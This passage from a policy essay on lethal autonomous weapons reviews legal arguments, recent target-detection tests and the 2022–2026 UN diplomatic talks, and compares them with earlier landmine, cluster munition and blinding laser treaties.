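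Another West Point author was more cautious about machines that follow rules. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, identified three difficulties: rules come in different kinds, their words vary in meaning, and applying them can require reasoning about the whole situation. To judge "hostile intent", for example, a machine may have to work out whether a man running towards a checkpoint intends to attack it or is running from somebody else, which may depend on something that happened two streets away. Schieman concluded that even a modest standard of legal compliance would require an ambitious research programme.

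A Lieber Institute post, republished by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, makes a less demanding proposal. It recommends using rules of engagement to regulate how armed forces use AI, including how soldiers and machines work together. Officers would interpret these rules, so nobody would have to translate every term into code.

Shany and Shereshevsky accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may be more precise than people and better at obeying the law. They object that such weapons would systematically use all the force they were authorised to use. The law of armed conflict permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but doesn't require them to, so a soldier can let a retreating enemy go. Better programming might not remove this objection. Programmers could limit a weapon's authority to targets who are firing, as Nasu suggested, but the person who launched it still couldn't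 show mercy to someone he had never seen.

### What recent tests have measured

Nasu and Korpela call doubts about whether autonomous weapons can distinguish military targets from civilians a technological challenge, and one recent test partly supports their view. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognise 15 types of military vehicle. They scored it from 0 to 100 on how well it found each vehicle, identified its type and marked its position. Camouflage cut the score from 86.6 to 56.8. The researchers then used an image generator to add artificial camouflage to some of the training pictures, and the score on real camouflage rose to 69.9, without lowering the score on vehicles in plain view.

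So a fairly easy fix recovered a little under half the loss. But the researchers knew which kinds of camouflage they were preparing for, and an enemy will look for one they haven't prepared for. The test was also easier than combat in one respect, because it mostly used close-up pictures taken at ground level. The main difficulty was telling similar armoured vehicles apart, which matters for avoiding fire on allies but has little bearing on the risk to a family car.

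Aerial pictures are harder for detectors. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of detectors on military footage from France and Norway. The best overall score, on the same kind of scale, was 15.9. No detector reached 10 on small objects seen from above, though the ready-made versions scored at least 58 on people who covered an area of at least 96 by 96 pixels.

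These figures make the technology look worse than it is. The detectors had been trained on civilian images, and some scored lower because the boxes they drew around tanks left out the gun barrels. No competent army would deploy them in that state, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that developers still need military training data. Their results give more reason to doubt that an off-the-shelf detector will work from a drone than to reject autonomous weapons in general.

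*Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) comes closer to the question of who is an enemy, though its targets were drones in a simulation. Three small commercial AI models had to choose responses to pictures of hostile and civilian drones, and each misjudged a civilian drone at least once. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified one white quadcopter as harmless and proposed capturing it safely. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the same drone as an enemy, partly because of the guards around its propellers. Stronger models might do better, but the example shows that an irrelevant detail can become a reason to attack.

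None of these tests required software to tell a fighter from a civilian. Liezenga and colleagues used a single category for all people and grouped tanks and civilian vans together as "vehicles". These scores are therefore indirect evidence at best for the central humanitarian claim.

### Weapons at war and software that advises

Evidence from the battlefield is more alarming but less precise. GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, says that autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants in complex urban areas. It ranks demilitarised zones as the easiest setting for such weapons, front lines as harder and cities as the hardest, which fits the arithmetic above. But it argues from what machines can understand and gives no error rates. Its table of weapons also lists only two in Ukraine, the American Switchblade and the Iranian Shahed-136,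 and both have a human in the loop, so any civilian deaths they cause are not clear evidence of what happens when a machine chooses the target.

Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* also notes the broad use of increasingly autonomous systems in Ukraine, but that description can include drones that do not choose their own targets. With terminal guidance, for example, a pilot picks out a vehicle on a screen and the drone steers itself through the last part of the flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Locking on to a target that a person has already chosen does not make a drone an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. The drone's accuracy would show how well software can follow a vehicle, but not whether software can tell which vehicle to attack.

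Some military software only advises people. It may search surveillance data and propose targets, but a person decides whether to attack. Nasu wrote in his Hunter 2-S post that AI had sped up Israeli intelligence work during the fighting in Gaza in May 2021, while commanders kept the final decision. Korpela's example on the podcast was a drone that watches where shells land and sends corrections to the gun crew. Their essay praises AI as an extra "oversight tool" against human error, which could refer to this kind of software. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover it.

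A human decision is not always much of a safeguard. Shany and Shereshevsky report that critics worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily. An officer who has a few seconds to approve each target may add little judgement of their own. So advisory software can also endanger civilians, but its record can't show whether weapons that choose their own targets would do better or worse.

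Nasu's reassurances about those weapons depend heavily on commanders restricting them to suitable places and targets. In March 2026, the ICRC reissued its position paper with a new summary, which warned of "recent trends towards loosening the constraints" on where armed forces may use autonomous weapons and against what. It cited growing military interest in swarms and in offensive weapons such as loitering munitions. If armed forces start using these weapons in towns instead of on empty ground, they will give up the precaution Nasu relied on most before anyone has published a test of whether the software can spare civilians without it.

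## Could a ban work? The diplomatic record since 2022

Nasu and Korpela expected governments not to agree on a ban, and so far they have been right, although a few governments were enough to prevent one. They also warned that a treaty without the major military powers would mainly hurt the states that joined it. This is harder to judge because no such treaty exists. The nearest evidence comes from earlier treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers.

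Their Council on Foreign Relations essay makes four political claims:

- States share too little interest in limiting autonomous weapons to agree on a treaty.
- Any treaty would be too vague to change what states do, or would stifle useful technology.
- Many of the states investing heavily in the technology would refuse to join.
- States that joined would give up weapons that could decide a future war, while their rivals kept them.

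### Four years of talks about talks

The Group of Governmental Experts met in July 2022 under a mandate that states had mostly carried over from earlier years, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. That year the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea offered a joint proposal based on existing law. Other states wanted a treaty, but the meeting ended without a decision to negotiate one.

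A State Department spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that treaty negotiations were "likely to fail" while states disagreed so fundamentally about their purpose. The spokesperson did not rule out a treaty later, once states had clarified how existing law applies. By November 2026, US officials were no longer open to a treaty, which they described as unnecessary.

In January 2023 the Pentagon updated its autonomous weapons policy, a change the essay had mentioned. The policy requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it bans nothing outright. Nasu and Korpela had warned that states that adopted self-restraint as policy would lose access to the technology. The Pentagon's policy shows that mild restraint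 need not have that effect, but it is little evidence of what a ban would do.

The following month the State Department launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to test their systems, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. This fits the essay's pessimism quite well, because many states will agree to good practice when nobody has to give up a weapon, but even then two of the main powers did not join.

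Pressure for a treaty was nevertheless growing. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross called on states to negotiate one by 2026. A month later 164 states voted for the first General Assembly resolution on the subject, five voted against and eight abstained, according to a guide by the Future of Life Institute (2024), an American non-profit that supports a treaty. Later resolutions added consultations in New York, which gave states outside the weapons convention a say.

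In 2023 the convention's members gave the Group the new task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument, as its chair reminded delegates in a United Nations (2025) transcript. The Group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair later told a United Nations (2026) preparatory meeting. That same day, diplomats had told Reuters reporter Le Poidevin that American and Russian opposition might prevent any agreement.

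### What 98, 130 and 163 count

Campaigners and journalists cite several figures for the number of states on the campaigners' side. The largest is 163, the number of countries that voted for a resolution in the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 29 October 2026, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Magnus Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. Five states voted against and nine abstained, according to Semblen's *UN Geneva talks on autonomous weapons rules* (2026), a comparison of news coverage. Stop Killer Robots gives two smaller figures in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) and another in the headline of *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

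| States | Date | What they had done |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | October 2026 | Voted for a General Assembly committee resolution |
| 130 | August 2026 | Expressed support for a binding instrument |
| 98 | November 2026 | Supported a binding instrument, by the Campaign's count halfway through the Review Conference |
| Over 70 | August 2026 | Said they were ready to negotiate from the Group's draft |

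All 193 UN members can vote in the General Assembly, but only 128 states belong to the convention, so 98 may be a larger share of the convention's members than 130 is of the UN's. The figures also measure different levels of commitment. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian, describes the 163 as ready to launch negotiations. That is probably too strong, since the United States and Britain both voted for the 2023 resolution and neither was ready to negotiate a treaty. Of these figures, the count of 70 or so states that accepted a particular text as a starting point is the best guide to how many would negotiate.

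### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, as Løvold (2026) had reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chairing the committee responsible, proposed 30 days over two years. The United States wanted five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

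In their working paper, which Edwards describes, US officials gave two practical reasons for preferring non-binding rules. They said governments could adopt such rules faster and update them as the technology changed, and that the rules would avoid creating a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified a treaty.

Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) that Russia stopped the conference from adopting its agenda on the first day. Russia objected to letting the European Union, an observer, take the floor. Delegates then worked informally all week. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that the conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

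The most detailed account of what followed is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Early in the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's plan for a binding protocol. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main terms in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday night, the treaty's supporters retreated from a protocol to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen still included the word "negotiate" and the phrase "including prohibitions and restrictions", both of which Russia reportedly rejected. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

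The final decision calls for states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and for the experts to report back in 2028. It leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. This is a small step beyond the 2023 mandate, because the Group must now work on an instrument and not just its elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the glass could be half full or half empty, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

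The Red Cross had asked for binding rules within a year. It said it regretted the outcome (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). The Campaign complained of a "watered-down mandate", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said delaying binding rules put civilians at risk.

Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia. But according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while the American delegates were looking for a text that everyone could accept. Both accounts may be right, since the Americans wanted to avoid committing to binding rules and Russia's obstruction helped them do so.

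The conference is evidence for Nasu and Korpela's claim about shared interest, but only for a body where every member has a veto. Most of the states attending wanted a treaty, and Schialer's plan would probably have passed by midweek under majority voting.

Their warning about vagueness also has some support. The GGE on LAWS's draft, *Rolling text* (2025), defines autonomous weapons in fairly clear and familiar terms, but its main safeguard is much looser. ThePrint quotes it as requiring armed forces to keep "context appropriate human judgment and control", which two armies could easily interpret differently. In November delegates added qualifications that would have made the instrument mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law. But much of that vagueness came from trying to satisfy governments that did not want a treaty. States negotiating without those governments could write a more precise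 text, though nobody can judge its wording until they do.

### Who would stay out

The United States, Russia and Israel all opposed binding rules before the conference, which is good evidence for the essay's claim that major developers would refuse to join. China's position is less clear. Bot Mutiny lists it among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one. China has said since 2018 that it would accept a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it has defined them as weapons that nobody can stop once they are running. That definition is so narrow that China could sign the ban and still build almost everything an army would want.

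Reports conflict on Britain's position on binding rules. Before the conference, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Reuters that Britain, France and Germany were proposing to negotiate an instrument and leave open whether it would be legally binding. Bot Mutiny lists all three among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. Two EU diplomats whom Stanciuc cites named Britain among the states resisting binding rules, whereas France wanted a partly binding "hybrid document" and Germany wanted an "international instrument".

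In 2025 Britain did not join 42 states, including France and Germany, in declaring the Group's draft ready for negotiation, according to *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for a treaty. In October 2026 it stayed out of a similar Irish-led statement by 50 states, again including France and Germany. With the United States, it had also sponsored draft articles based on existing law, which are listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Yet Britain was not hostile to the process, and its working paper called the Group's discussions "constructive and detailed" (United Kingdom, 2025).

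So Britain was apparently willing to negotiate but not to promise in advance to be bound by the result, and it was further from supporting a treaty than France or Germany. SIPRI (2025) had warned that the debate can falsely look like a choice between being for or against a treaty. Nasu and Korpela's claim oversimplifies in the same way. It fits the United States and Russia, but France and Germany might well join a treaty they had helped to write.

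### Making a treaty without the major powers

Campaigners answer that a treaty can work even if those powers stay out. Once most states have banned a weapon, they argue, making or using it becomes shameful, and states outside the treaty come under pressure from allies, investors and their own voters. Their main examples are the landmine and cluster munition treaties, which governments frustrated with the weapons convention negotiated outside it. Canada led the talks on the mine ban, and Norway led the "Oslo Process" that produced the cluster munitions treaty. Løvold thinks supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons must now negotiate outside the convention too. Rauf expects them to wait for the results of the 2027 and 2028 talks.

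The Campaign also points to a way around the veto within the convention. Under Article 8, any member can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of members agree, the UN must call a conference open to all states. A majority is 65, and by the Campaign's count 66 members have said they are ready to negotiate from the Group's draft. But Article 8 also requires states to adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980, so Russia could argue that it still had a veto over adoption.

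Leaving the convention also has a disadvantage. The United States told the Secretary-General that the Group benefits from delegates with military and technical experience. A treaty drafted mostly by states that don't build these weapons might be legally clearer but less practical in the field.

The mine ban changed behaviour. Member states have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States never joined, but it has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991. It never joined the cluster munitions treaty either, yet in 2016 Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped producing them after years of criticism from campaigners and investors.

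This pressure weakened when the war in Ukraine made the weapons useful again. In 2023 the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions from its stockpile, and a year later it approved anti-personnel mines as well. Russia, which belongs to neither treaty, has used both weapons widely in Ukraine. Stigma seems to have restrained the United States while it had little need for the weapons, and to have had little effect on Russia. Campaigners can fairly call the American restraint a success, but it is also what Nasu feared when he said that the United States depends on public support in a way its rivals do not.

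### The ban on blinding lasers

The 1995 protocol bans only lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the weapons convention's members agreed on it before any army had used such lasers widely. A Chinese company was offering one for sale that year, and the US Army was developing another, which the Pentagon cancelled. China, Russia and eventually the United States joined the protocol.

The protocol on blinding laser weapons is evidence that a weapons treaty can be precise without being stifling. It bans a narrow class of weapon and leaves armies free to use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. They have since built lasers that shoot down drones. A treaty that banned only certain autonomous weapons could similarly allow other military uses of autonomy, but it would be harder to define the banned weapons, because a machine's independence is harder to specify than a laser's power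 and purpose.

The ban on blinding lasers is weaker evidence that the major powers would join a ban on autonomous weapons. Every army had soldiers who could be blinded, and none had come to rely on the lasers, so states had the shared interest that Nasu and Korpela consider essential. Autonomous weapons are already more valuable to the states that have them. For example, according to Stanciuc, the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

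### The withdrawals of 2025

Recent departures from the mine ban treaty are the best evidence for the essay's claim that a ban would disarm only law-abiding states. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving, and Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty. Their governments had concluded that they could no longer do without a weapon that Russia was free to use.

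But the states that left the mine ban were a small minority. More than 150 stayed, including Norway, which also borders Russia. The departures also show that a ban can let its members leave. A state at peace can withdraw from the treaty with six months' notice, but one already at war cannot leave until the war ends. Ukraine therefore announced a "suspension" instead, which the treaty does not provide for.

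A state leaving a ban on autonomous weapons might need longer to catch up than one leaving a ban on mines, because a factory can start making mines fairly quickly, but software that picks out targets needs training data and testing. How far behind the state would be depends on what the treaty had banned. Under the Campaign's scheme, it could have kept building drones that hunt tanks under human control, and would mainly lack the software for finding people.

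That overlap would also make cheating easy. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but a drone that waits for its operator's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. Nasu and Korpela don't raise this problem, though it would strengthen their case, because a state that complied with a ban might not know that its neighbour was violating it.
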